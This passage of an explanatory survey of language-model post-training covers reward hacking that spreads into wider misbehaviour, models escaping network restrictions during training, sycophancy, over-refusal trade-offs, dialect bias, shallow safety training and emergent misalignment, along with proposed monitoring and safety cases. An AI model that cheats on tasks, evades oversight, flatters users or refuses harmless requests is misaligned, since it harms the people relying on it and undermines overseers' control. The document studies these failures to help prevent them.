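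One explanation is that text about cheating often appears alongside other bad behaviour in the pretraining data, so a model that learns to cheat also becomes more likely to act like a bad character. The most surprising of the three successful remedies supports this explanation. The researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in these tasks. It still cheated, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared, presumably because cheating with permission does not suggest a bad character. The other two remedies were to prevent the cheating and to use more varied situations in safety training.

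The experiment shows that ordinary training tasks can produce this effect, but not how often they do. The researchers gave the model information on how to cheat and chose tasks that allowed it. A developer who catches most cheating early might see little or none of the wider effect.

### Risks during the training run

In pretraining, instruction tuning and DPO, the model only assigns probabilities to existing text, but in reinforcement learning it writes new text that other software may act on. Even Ai2 had to run code its model wrote on cloud servers to calculate the rewards. Companies that train models to use tools give them access to more systems, so a model can do damage before anyone has decided whether to release it.

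Testing before release carries the same risk. Anthropic has disclosed four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during evaluations, one involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Tests can also miss problems that appear only with longer use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks revealed failures that the company's existing tests had not caught.

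In September 2026, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days after a model in training got around its network restrictions and gained limited internet access, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report. Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model, with a full safety case as the long-term goal. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Other safety-critical industries have long used them, and OpenAI wants to apply them earlier, during training. It acknowledges that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be difficult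 because each new level of capability brings unexpected behaviour.

The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes the main technical proposals. Developers should remove tasks that reward cheating, isolate the training systems, keep tamper-proof records of what models do, and use monitoring that can pause a run automatically. They should also hide a model's written reasoning from automated graders, since a model rewarded for reasoning that looks good could learn to leave out the information that monitoring depends on.

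The proposals, as reported in IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, also call for several senior managers to review each safety case, with any one of them able to veto the run. Developers should also be able to trace every later use of a misaligned model's outputs, for instance as training data or as grades for another model. This matters because a related model could pick up a trait from data that looks harmless, as the experiments on hidden traits in number sequences show.

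By November, OpenAI had begun to use safety cases and had decided to train its frontier models without live internet access. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company relies more on isolation and monitoring during training because it is less certain how the model will behave at that stage. OpenAI estimates that its expanded monitoring adds 20 per cent to the computation used to run the models it covers, as reported in Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

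A developer that takes these precautions alone may fall behind its competitors, so OpenAI has also proposed shared limits on capability. A company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before its models passed a limit. According to InfoCom's Greek news report *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI would base the limits partly on perplexity, which is calculated from the pretraining loss and measures how well a model predicts text. The proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and does not capture gains from step-by-step reasoning, which reinforcement learning often produces.

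## Flattery, bias and refusals after preference training

After preference training, a model may agree too readily, reflect some people's values more than others', and refuse too quickly. These faults may come from the training method, from the people or models that judge the answers, or from the base model. Some experiments can distinguish these sources.

### How agreement becomes reward

Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or good advice. If a user writes that ibuprofen must be fine with blood pressure tablets because it needs no prescription, a sycophantic model agrees.

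*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found sycophancy in five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants praised a piece of writing more when the user claimed to like it. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98 per cent of questions when the user challenged its answer.

The researchers took 15,000 comparisons from a public Anthropic dataset to see whether human judgements could explain this. GPT-4 labelled each pair for 23 features, such as which response was more truthful, and a statistical model used the labels to predict the rater's choice. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors, although raters also favoured truthful responses. No single feature changed a response's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points.

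Training can turn a small preference like this into a strong tendency. Suppose that agreeing with the user raises a response's chance of being preferred from 50 to 56 per cent. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the reward difference is ln(0.56/0.44), or 0.24. With β at 0.1, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of the agreeable response by e^(0.24/0.1), or about 11. A model that agreed a fifth of the time before training would then agree nearly three-quarters of the time. When the user is wrong, the reward for accuracy should counteract this effect, but only if the judge can recognise the mistake.

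Sharma and colleagues tested this on the reward model for Claude 2, using 266 common misconceptions. The model scored a persuasive response that endorsed the misconception above a correction with no explanation 95 per cent of the time. Corrections that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the false response, but on the hardest misconceptions the false response scored higher 45 per cent of the time. Crowdworkers without internet access also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder, so collecting more judgements from non-experts may not solve the problem.

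### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, when about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT and withdrew it within days because it was too sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

OpenAI's reinforcement learning already combined several rewards, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users liked the response. The update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Users who click these buttons are often rating a response that agreed or disagreed with them, whereas contractors rate answers to other people's questions. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested individually,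 but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account published a few days earlier, attributes the problem to too much emphasis on short-term feedback.

The model generally did well in automated tests before release, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. But OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up clicks, the same signal it had just added to the reward, so the trial was unlikely to expose a model that pleased people too much. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, even though its Model Spec explicitly discouraged it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company released it because the test and trial results were good.

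The release finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous model, which took about 24 hours. A new system prompt could suppress some of the behaviour within hours, but the tendency was in the parameters, so OpenAI had to replace the model.

Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and give more weight to hands-on testing. It also promised to block a launch over problems such as deception or unreliability, even when user trials looked good. It planned to let volunteers try some models early and to weigh long-term satisfaction more heavily when using feedback. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. Neither of its two accounts includes a comparison with a model trained without the thumbs signal, so we can't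 tell from them how much of the problem that signal caused.

### Raters, AI judges and user profiles

Agreement is a fault only when the user is wrong or needs to hear an objection. In *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta therefore assessed each user's claim before judging the response. They examined three sets of human comparisons.

| Dataset | Who compared the responses | Preferred response more agreeable | Preferred response less agreeable | Difference for invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
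|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic) | Crowdworkers imagining they had written the request | 35.5% | 24.9% | +3.4 points |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public site for comparing models | 28.4% | 19.8% | +23.4 points |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | 15.8% | 14.3% | −2.3 points |

Raters in the first two datasets favoured agreeable responses, but often in cases where the user was right. When the user made an invalid moral claim, Chatbot Arena's users also favoured agreeable responses, while Community Alignment's annotators slightly preferred less agreeable ones. This suggests that whether raters prefer flattery depends on who they are and what the developer asks them to do. But the datasets also contain different questions and responses, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train models on them, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the raters.

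AI judges can reward flattery too. The researchers asked Claude to write scoring instructions for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The instructions for social harmony rewarded responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". For each of 20 values, the researchers then trained one small Llama model with instructions that promoted the value and another with instructions that promoted its opposite. Inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9 per cent in models trained on the values and 36.9 per cent in those trained on their opposites. The effect is small, and the researchers had picked values likely to produce it. With 20 values chosen at random, the difference went in both directions.

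Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in Claude 2 before reinforcement learning began, so pretraining and instruction tuning probably contributed to it. Reinforcement learning then increased some forms of sycophancy.

The prompt also affects sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, invented messages designed to invite agreement. Adding a one-paragraph profile of the supposed user raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 for GPT-4o mini. A profile of someone else made little difference. Even without a profile, rates of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.2 to 47.9 per cent across the models, so current training does not inevitably produce sycophancy. The messages were a stress test, so these rates don't show how often the models flatter real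 users.

The models also agreed inappropriately with users who seemed closed to disagreement more than twice as often as with users who seemed open to it, although the closed-minded users may have needed correction most. Bhattacharjee and colleagues cite a 2026 study in *Science* by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, which found that sycophantic AI makes people more dependent on it and less inclined to act for others' benefit.

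Better judges of responses would help reduce sycophancy. In one test by Sharma and colleagues, a model told to be sycophantic wrote 4,096 responses to each misconception. On the hardest misconceptions, the response Claude 2's reward model picked was sycophantic about 75 per cent of the time, compared with about 25 per cent for an ideal judge that always preferred the truth. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend recruiting more representative raters and balancing the data so that it doesn't reward agreement where users need correction. They also suggest leaving out the user's profile when a task calls for factual correction.

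### Whose preferences the model learns

Raters also disagree about values, and the usual training methods do little to preserve that disagreement. Suppose 60 per cent of people prefer a blunt answer to a moral question and 40 per cent prefer a gentle one. If a developer asks five random people and records only the majority's choice, the blunt answer wins 68 per cent of the time. This raises the reward difference between the two answers from 0.41 to 0.77. But even with the smaller difference and β at 0.1, a policy that started by giving each answer half the time would end up giving the blunt one 98 per cent of the time.

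Sharma and colleagues suggest combining more people's judgements as one way to reduce sycophancy. A majority vote works well when people disagree because some of them have made a mistake. But it also removes minority values, and the final label doesn't show whether a rejected judgement was a mistake or reflected different values.

Sencar and colleagues, who built training data from Islamic ethics, describe three alternatives to a single averaged answer. A model can present a range of reasonable views, let users choose the values behind its answers, or follow one stated framework. A range of views may not help someone who wants a recommendation. Adapting to each user respects differences, but the experiment with user profiles suggests that it can increase sycophancy. People can inspect a stated framework, but it may suit only those who accept it. Recruiting raters from more groups makes the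 data more representative, but the developer must still decide how much weight to give each group.

### Prejudice that direct questions miss

Human feedback may teach a model to avoid openly prejudiced statements without removing the prejudice. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues tested this in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (2024), using a method from sociolinguistics in which listeners judge speakers from recordings in different dialects.

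Researchers gave models short texts in African American Language (AAL) or standard American English, such as "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream" and the same sentence with "I am". The texts never mentioned race. The researchers measured which adjectives the models associated with each writer. In a separate test, they asked the models about African Americans directly.

The adjectives that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 most strongly associated with African Americans were all positive when the models were asked directly, but all negative when they were given only text in the dialect. Across the 12 models tested, the associations with AAL were more negative than any stereotypes of African Americans recorded in studies of people, including one from 1933. The models also matched AAL writers with less prestigious jobs. In a hypothetical murder case, they chose the death penalty more often when the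 defendant's statement was in AAL. Tests with other dialects, including Appalachian English, showed that a general bias against non-standard English could not explain the results.

GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5 showed the prejudice without any training on human feedback, so it can arise before preference training. Hofmann and colleagues conclude that human feedback widens the gap between models' explicit statements and their associations with a dialect. One likely reason is that raters can easily mark down an openly racist answer, while unequal treatment of two writers is much harder to see in a single answer.

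Later studies confirm the covert prejudice, but not all of the original findings. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, asked DeepSeek-V3, a Llama 3.1 model and a small OpenAI model to rate 2,019 pairs of tweets with the same meaning in the two dialects. The models still rated the AAL tweets more negatively, especially when they saw both versions together, as they might when ranking job applicants. Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, tested ten models on judgements related to housing and found similar prejudice in all of them, which was even stronger against Nigerian Pidgin than against AAL.

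The evidence on open prejudice is less consistent. Kondapally and colleagues found that naming the dialect made the ratings more unequal. This seems to contradict the earlier study by Hofmann and colleagues, although that study named a racial group rather than a dialect. *Aligning to What?* (2025) found unfavourable associations with African Americans in every model it tested, even when the prompt named the group. Preference training therefore doesn't reliably produce even the openly favourable associations that Hofmann and colleagues observed.

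Reward models may add to the problem. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites evidence that they often score AAL texts lower and steer conversations towards White mainstream English. As a remedy, Kondapally and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model to give both versions of a tweet the same ratings. This reduced the bias for some traits when the model was given one tweet at a time, but did so less consistently when it was given both versions together.

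### What a reward model inherits

Even with the right raters, a developer may end up with a model whose values did not all come from them. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) found in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* that a reward model keeps some leanings of the language model it was built from.

In one study, ten reward models scored every token in their vocabularies as an answer to prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A model built on Google's Gemma gave its highest scores to versions of "Love". One built on Meta's Llama scored "Freedom" highest, even though the same developer had trained both on the same preference data. Across the ten, models built on Llama ranked words about individual achievement higher than those built on Gemma did, and ranked words about relationships lower. The pretrained Llama and Gemma models differed in the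 same way in their token probabilities, which suggests that the difference came from pretraining.

Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models from both families, using identical data and settings. With 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed early in training but never closed. It took about 100,000 comparisons to largely overcome it. In a further test, the gap between Alibaba's Qwen and the other two families remained even after 100,000 comparisons. Another team's reward models still differed greatly after more than 630,000, perhaps because that team's method deliberately preserves part of the original language model.

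So preference data can override some of what a model learned in pretraining, but the amount needed depends on the base model and the method. The experiments mainly test one-word answers and a single contrast in values, so they don't show how much the bias would affect ordinary conversation. The base model can also influence RLHF through the reward model, which inherits its biases, and through the KL penalty, which keeps the policy close to its starting point.

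### The two kinds of refusal error

A model can err by answering a harmful request or refusing a harmless one. Developers measure the first error as a share of all harmful requests and the second, the over-refusal rate, as a share of all harmless ones. The invented figures below, for 100 harmful requests and 900 harmless ones, show what might happen if a model estimated the risk of each request and refused those above a threshold.

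| Refuse if estimated risk is above | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 40 (40%) | 9 (1%) |
| 50% | 15 (15%) | 45 (5%) |
| 20% | 4 (4%) | 180 (20%) |

Lowering the threshold from 50 to 20 per cent blocks 11 more harmful requests but also refuses 135 more harmless ones. This happens because some harmless requests look riskier than some harmful ones. A more accurate estimate of risk could reduce both errors, but the aim of a request isn't always clear from its wording, since a worried parent and a poisoner might both ask how much ibuprofen is dangerous.

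### Scoring the answer instead of the request

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI tried to avoid this trade-off in GPT-5. Its earlier model, o3, had learned to either comply or refuse. It fully answered a technical question about fireworks, but refused to give the same information when the wording sounded slightly more suspicious.

The new method builds on deliberative alignment, in which a model learns to reason about written safety rules. During reinforcement learning, the reward is the product of two scores from 0 to 1, one for how helpful the answer is and one for how well it follows the safety rules.

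| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed instructions | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Overview with some risky detail | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| General overview with advice on protecting a car | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |

The model does best when it gives as much help as the rules allow. It should still refuse a user who openly states a harmful purpose, even if they ask only for general information.

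Yuan and colleagues trained two models, one to refuse and one to give safe completions, and tested both on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT. The safe-completion model gave safer answers when the user's aim was unclear. In a separate comparison, human reviewers rated 90 per cent of the safe-completion model's answers safe, compared with 87 per cent of the refusal-trained model's. They found the safe-completion model's answers more helpful in 53 per cent of cases and less helpful in 30 per cent. Because the two models differed only in their safety training, the improvement probably comes from the method.

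GPT-5 also improved on o3. On prompts related to biological risks, 14.7 per cent of its unsafe answers could have caused moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7 per cent of o3's. But GPT-5 differed from o3 in many other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence of the method's effect.

The results are weaker evidence that the method reduces over-refusal. The main results give average helpfulness, not the share of harmless requests that each model refused. In the controlled test, helpfulness improved only slightly on harmless prompts and most on malicious ones. Some of the large gain on malicious prompts comes from the scoring scale, which gave a bare refusal 1 out of 4 and general safety information 2. The new method also did slightly worse on safety for malicious requests about illegal activity, although Yuan and colleagues think the extra failures were probably less serious. The reward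 scores each answer separately, so it may miss harm that builds up over several answers.

Other researchers prefer to keep a firm line between requests a model answers and requests it refuses. *ALTSTEER* (2026) steers a model's internal activations so that it refuses the same requests but explains why and offers a safe alternative. This makes a mistaken refusal less frustrating, but someone with a harmless question still doesn't get the answer.

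## How the stages affect one another

The version of a model that scores best at the end of one stage isn't always the best start for the next, though developers usually use those scores to choose which version to pass on. When Ai2 limited the length of the preferred responses for the smaller Olmo 3 Instruct, the model scored lower in mathematics after DPO than it did without the limit, but finished ahead after reinforcement learning. Ettinger and colleagues suspect this was because the reinforcement learning run allowed only about 8,000 tokens per response, so a concise model could fit more reasoning into each attempt.

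### Preference training before reinforcement learning

Ai2 also tested whether reinforcement learning needs a preference stage before it. It gave one copy of the instruction-tuned 7-billion-parameter Think model 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning directly, and put another copy through DPO first.

| Training | Average of ten tests | GPQA (science) | AIME 2025 (mathematics) | IFEval (checkable instructions) |
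|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning only | 70.1 | 45.8 | 57.6 | 77.9 |
| Then DPO | 72.7 | 48.6 | 62.7 | 75.9 |
| Then reinforcement learning | 71.9 | 42.7 | 62.4 | 82.8 |
| Then DPO and reinforcement learning | 74.1 | 50.2 | 64.2 | 82.3 |

Reinforcement learning raised the average score by 1.8 points without DPO and by 1.4 points after it, so the gains from the two stages nearly add up. The models with and without DPO ended up at about the same level on abilities that reinforcement learning trained directly, such as following precise instructions. The model with DPO kept its lead in areas that reinforcement learning did not improve, such as chat. Each setup was run only once, so differences of about a point could be chance.

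For RL-Zero, which skips both earlier stages, Ai2 started from the 7-billion-parameter base model. Ai2 trained the mathematics version on 13,300 problems, and its AIME scores rose steeply over the first couple of hundred steps and slowly after that. Mid-training had already done part of the job of instruction tuning by training the base model on reasoning traces, and this seems to matter. When Ai2 tried the same training on an early base model with too little of that material, the responses did not get longer, and the model did not learn to check its work or backtrack from mistakes.

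### Diminishing returns and forgetting

In *EvoLM*, Qi, Nie and colleagues (2025) studied the whole sequence by training more than 100 models of 1 billion and 4 billion parameters from scratch. They first trained each model on educational web pages, then continued training most of them on mathematical ones, a stage that corresponds to mid-training. After that, they tuned the models on worked mathematics problems and applied reinforcement learning with checked answers.

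The gains from extra pretraining soon shrank. The 1-billion-parameter model's average score on general tests rose from 46 to 52 per cent as its pretraining text grew from 20 billion to 80 billion tokens, but by less than a point over the next 80 billion. The pattern was similar after instruction tuning. When the researchers took each model's most common answer from 16 attempts at a mathematics problem, accuracy was 8 per cent after 20 billion tokens of pretraining, 15 per cent after 80 billion and 17 per cent after 320 billion. Some scores on other kinds of reasoning fell after 160 billion.

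Qi and colleagues put saturation at about 80 to 160 tokens per parameter. Ai2 trained the larger Olmo 3 model on about 170 tokens per parameter and the smaller one on 850. This doesn't show that Ai2 wasted money, because its models are larger than those in the study and were trained on more varied text. Qi and colleagues caution that they studied no models above 4 billion parameters.

Training on more mathematical text also made the models worse at general tests. Mixing some of the original web text back in, which researchers call replay, reduced this decline and could also help with mathematics. After instruction tuning, a model trained on 50 billion tokens of mathematics solved 19.3 per cent of a set of school problems, while one trained on 42 billion tokens of mathematics and 8 billion of general text solved 21.0 per cent. However, models trained with 1.6 billion or 16 billion tokens of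 general text solved only 16.2 and 15.2 per cent. Because the scores don't change steadily with the amount of general text, they are poor evidence for any exact proportion.

Each stage also limited what the next could do. Without the mathematical pretraining, reinforcement learning sometimes left a model worse than instruction tuning alone. Mathematics scores improved for up to about eight passes through the instruction examples, but scores on other kinds of reasoning peaked after two to four, and the extra passes left less for reinforcement learning to improve. When the researchers divided 100,000 problems between instruction tuning and reinforcement learning, a larger share for instruction tuning improved mathematics scores, while a larger share for reinforcement learning improved scores on code, logic and other unfamiliar tasks.

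### When longer pretraining does harm

More pretraining can improve a base model but make it perform worse after instruction tuning. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) compared versions of an early 1-billion-parameter OLMo from different points in its pretraining in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*. The version trained on 3 trillion tokens was a better base model than the one trained on 2.3 trillion. But after both were instruction-tuned on a dataset from Anthropic, the 3-trillion-token version scored up to 3 per cent lower on a chat test and about 2 per cent lower on general tests, roughly the level of a version with half as much pretraining.

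The researchers argue that this happens because longer pretraining makes the parameters more sensitive to change. They tested this by adding random noise to the parameters of much smaller models. The same amount of noise did more damage to the models with more pretraining, and so did fine-tuning with a fixed step size. Suppose that an extra trillion tokens lowers a base model's loss by 0.02 but makes fine-tuning raise the loss by 0.03 more than before. The tuned model's loss is then 0.01 higher, despite the extra pretraining. Smaller steps in fine-tuning reduce the damage but also limit what the model can learn.

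Comparisons between versions from one long pretraining run are weakened because developers shrink the step size as the run goes on, so the versions differ in more than the number of tokens. Qi and colleagues found that a model whose entire run covered 40 billion tokens solved about twice as many easy competition problems, given 16 attempts at each, as a model taken from the 40-billion-token point of a longer run. To avoid this problem, Springer and colleagues trained their small models with a complete step-size schedule for every length, and still found the effect.

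The effect did not appear in tests of 7-billion-parameter models trained on up to 3 trillion tokens, or about 430 tokens per parameter. The 1-billion-parameter model was trained on roughly 3,000 tokens per parameter. The smaller Olmo 3 model's ratio lies between these, and no one has reported the same test on it.

### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

If reinforcement learning only makes a model more likely to give answers it could already produce, pretraining and mid-training set the limit on what a reasoning model can do. If reinforcement learning also adds abilities, a developer can use it to make up for a weaker base model.

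Researchers test this by giving a model several attempts at each problem and measuring pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. If a base model has a 10 per cent chance of solving each problem in a set on any attempt, its pass@1 is 10 per cent and its pass@16 is 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or 81 per cent. If, after reinforcement learning, it always solves 40 per cent of the problems and never solves the others, both scores are 40 per cent. The model then solves four times as many problems on a single attempt, but only about half as many when given 16.

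Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) reported this kind of crossing in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* Models trained with reinforcement learning did better than their base models when each had one attempt at a problem, but the base models did better when each had many attempts. Qi and colleagues saw a similar change within single training runs. Accuracy on one attempt kept improving for 8 to 16 epochs, but pass@16, the share of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts, fell after about four. The share of correct attempts kept rising on the problems a model could still solve.

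Ai2's results suggest the opposite. In RL-Zero, the pass@32 score on AIME rose along with the single-attempt score, and Ettinger and colleagues conclude that training took the model beyond its initial abilities. Alternatively, the base model may have memorised the test questions, and reinforcement learning merely drew out the answers. To check, Ai2 repeated the training with random rewards. Other researchers had found that random rewards could raise scores when test questions had leaked into the training data, but here no score improved. However, AIME has only 30 problems a year, so a few extra solutions can noticeably change the score.

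RRV and colleagues cite further studies in which models learned through reinforcement learning to combine skills they had learned separately, and others that found gains beyond the base model only under particular conditions. Their own experiment suggests that variety in the earlier data is one such condition. They had a 3-billion-parameter Llama model write up to 64 correct solutions to each of about 7,100 school mathematics problems, using different strategies such as working backwards or splitting the problem into parts. They then trained the model on these solutions before reinforcement learning. This raised pass@64 by 2 to 7 points on six mathematics tests, compared with reinforcement learning alone.

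A model that has learned only one way to begin a solution barely changes in a training step, even when that way fails, because the size of the change depends on how the model distributes probability among tokens. If all but a small probability ε is on one token, a step changes that token's probability in proportion to ε². If the probability is split equally among N tokens, the change is proportional to (1/N)(1 − 1/N). With ε at 0.01, the first quantity is 0.0001. With four equally likely tokens, the second is 0.19, nearly 2,000 times as large.

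The two sides disagree partly because they count abilities differently. A language model gives almost any text some tiny probability, so with unlimited attempts a base model would solve everything and reinforcement learning could never add an ability. By that standard, raising the chance of a correct proof from one in a billion to one in two is only "sharpening", though most users would call it a new ability. Tests with 16 or 256 attempts avoid this extreme, but the number of attempts is still a choice. There is good evidence that training can narrow a model's range, but it does not establish that training must do so, since the experiments differ in the mix of earlier data, the length of the run and the kind of task.

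### One objective for every stage

Pretraining, mid-training and instruction tuning all raise the probability of given text. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* that suitable forms of reinforcement learning do the same with the model's own successful answers. On this view, reinforcement learning is not fundamentally different from the other stages, even though it raises a reward.

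Let p(x) be the probability that the model's answer to a prompt x passes an automatic check. This is the sum of the probabilities π(y|x) of all the correct answers y. Instead of raising p directly, a method called MaxRL raises its logarithm. The slope of the logarithm of any quantity is the quantity's own slope divided by the quantity, which gives

∇ log p(x) = Σ (π(y|x)/p(x)) × ∇ log π(y|x), summed over the correct answers y

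Here ∇ is the gradient, and the fraction is the probability of an answer among the correct answers only. So the right-hand side is exactly what instruction tuning would calculate if its examples were correct answers written by the model itself.

The model writes a group of answers to each prompt. If two out of eight are correct, each correct answer gets a weight of one divided by the success rate, or 4, and each wrong one gets 0. A simpler method, REINFORCE, gives each correct answer a weight of 1 however hard the problem is. It trains on the same correct answers but gives more influence to prompts that the model already solves often. Unlike both methods, GRPO also makes wrong answers less likely.

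On this view, a stage is just a period in which all the training text comes from one source. A developer could let the sources overlap and change their proportions gradually. Some already do this in part. Ai2 puts instruction data into mid-training, and OpenAI mixed pretraining text into InstructGPT's reinforcement learning. The scheme doesn't cover every stage, though. Song and colleagues leave out DPO, which compares two responses.

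The test of this idea used a model with 124 million parameters, 20 billion tokens of general text and 510 million tokens of solved reasoning puzzles. The reinforcement learning stage used puzzles that combined the same steps in new ways. In the usual sequence, the model trained on the general text, then on the solved puzzles, and then with reinforcement learning. In the unified version, the solved puzzles appeared in the last part of pretraining and again during reinforcement learning.

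After reinforcement learning, the best unified models solved more puzzles than the best staged ones, including puzzles larger than any in training, and kept more of their general ability. Before reinforcement learning, a staged model had the higher puzzle score, so a developer who compared the models then would have picked the wrong one.

Song and colleagues found that the unified models' advantage was less clear when they counted total computation. The unified models were more accurate at the smallest budget and the large ones, but the staged models were more accurate in between. The comparison also uses each method's best result, and the researchers tried more versions of the unified method.

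In a second experiment, they used reinforcement learning to train a 760-million-parameter model on mathematics, taking up to 5 per cent of its training text from mid-training data. Its mathematics score stayed about the same or fell slightly, and its coding accuracy fell, but it forgot less of the earlier text. After the researchers later trained it on coding, it outperformed the staged model.

The larger Olmo 3 has about 260 times as many parameters as the puzzle model. An experiment on puzzles with known answers cannot show whether overlapping stages would help a large assistant, which has to learn many tasks at once and be safe and pleasant to use. A large model may also forget less, which would leave less for mixing to fix. The derivation doesn't depend on model size, but the results do, and Song and colleagues acknowledge that they found no single best mixture and no law for predicting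 what would happen at other sizes.

### How deep safety training goes

Safety training also has to remain effective through what comes after it. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), Xiangyu Qi, Ashwinee Panda and colleagues compared chat models with their base models, measuring how much their token probabilities differed at each position in responses to harmful requests. The difference was large for the first few tokens and much smaller after that.

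A refusal usually opens with words such as "I cannot". Pretraining data contains many passages that begin this way, and few of them go on to give instructions. In experiments, a base model given the opening of a refusal usually completed the refusal, even without safety training. Safety training can therefore achieve most of its effect by making that opening more probable. The usual loss does not require more than this, because the example refusals never show a response that starts to comply and then refuses.

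The protection from safety training is fragile because it depends on how a response begins. If anything leads the model to begin differently, its later tokens are not much safer than the base model's. In experiments, adding training examples in which a response starts to go wrong and then turns into a refusal made models more robust. Safety also lasted better when limits were placed on how far later fine-tuning could change the first few tokens.

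Many companies fine-tune a finished model for their own work, which can make it less safe even when the new examples are harmless. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (2023), by Xiangyu Qi and others, measured this effect. After tuning on the Alpaca examples, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave harmful responses to 31.8 per cent of a set of harmful requests, up from 5.5 per cent. For a small Llama 2 chat model, the rate rose from 0.3 to 16.1 per cent. A set of helpful answers contains few or no refusals, so the model lowers its loss by starting to answer straight away.

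Ai2's own later training stages lowered safety scores much less. The larger Olmo 3 Instruct lost about 3 points on the safety tests in DPO and finished at 89.5 after reinforcement learning. The smaller one fell from 89.5 after instruction tuning to 87.6 at the end. Ai2 checked safety throughout, which a company tuning a model to answer questions about its products may never do.

### When narrow training spreads

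Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even when the examples are harmless, and training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can lead to bad behaviour in unrelated areas. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming examples in which the assistant wrote code with security flaws and did not tell the user. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the model then gave misaligned answers about 20 per cent of the time, for instance by praising the idea of AI ruling over people or by giving dangerous advice. The original GPT-4o almost never did.

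A control model tuned on secure code showed no such change, so programming examples alone were not responsible. A second control model, tuned on the same flawed code but with users requesting it for a security class, did not become misaligned either. The effect therefore depended on what the examples implied about the assistant's intentions. It also differed from a loss of refusals, because the misaligned model still refused many harmful requests that a model tuned to comply would answer.

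The 20 per cent figure comes from questions chosen because they brought out the behaviour, and the rate was lower on a broader set. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues produced the same effect with bad medical advice instead of code, in models as small as half a billion parameters. A model tuned on careless answers about ibuprofen and similar drugs could therefore become worse in areas that no medical test would cover.

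In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers identified a direction in a model's internal activations that became more active after this kind of tuning and was also active on text about morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made a model misbehave, and weakening it made a misaligned model behave better. On this account, pretraining gives a model many characters to imitate, and tuning on flawed code makes it more likely to imitate a bad one. This also fits Anthropic's experiment on reward hacking, where permission to cheat prevented most of the wider misbehaviour. In OpenAI's tests, tuning on a few hundred good examples largely reversed the damage, but a developer would have to notice the problem before applying this fix.

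### Starting before post-training

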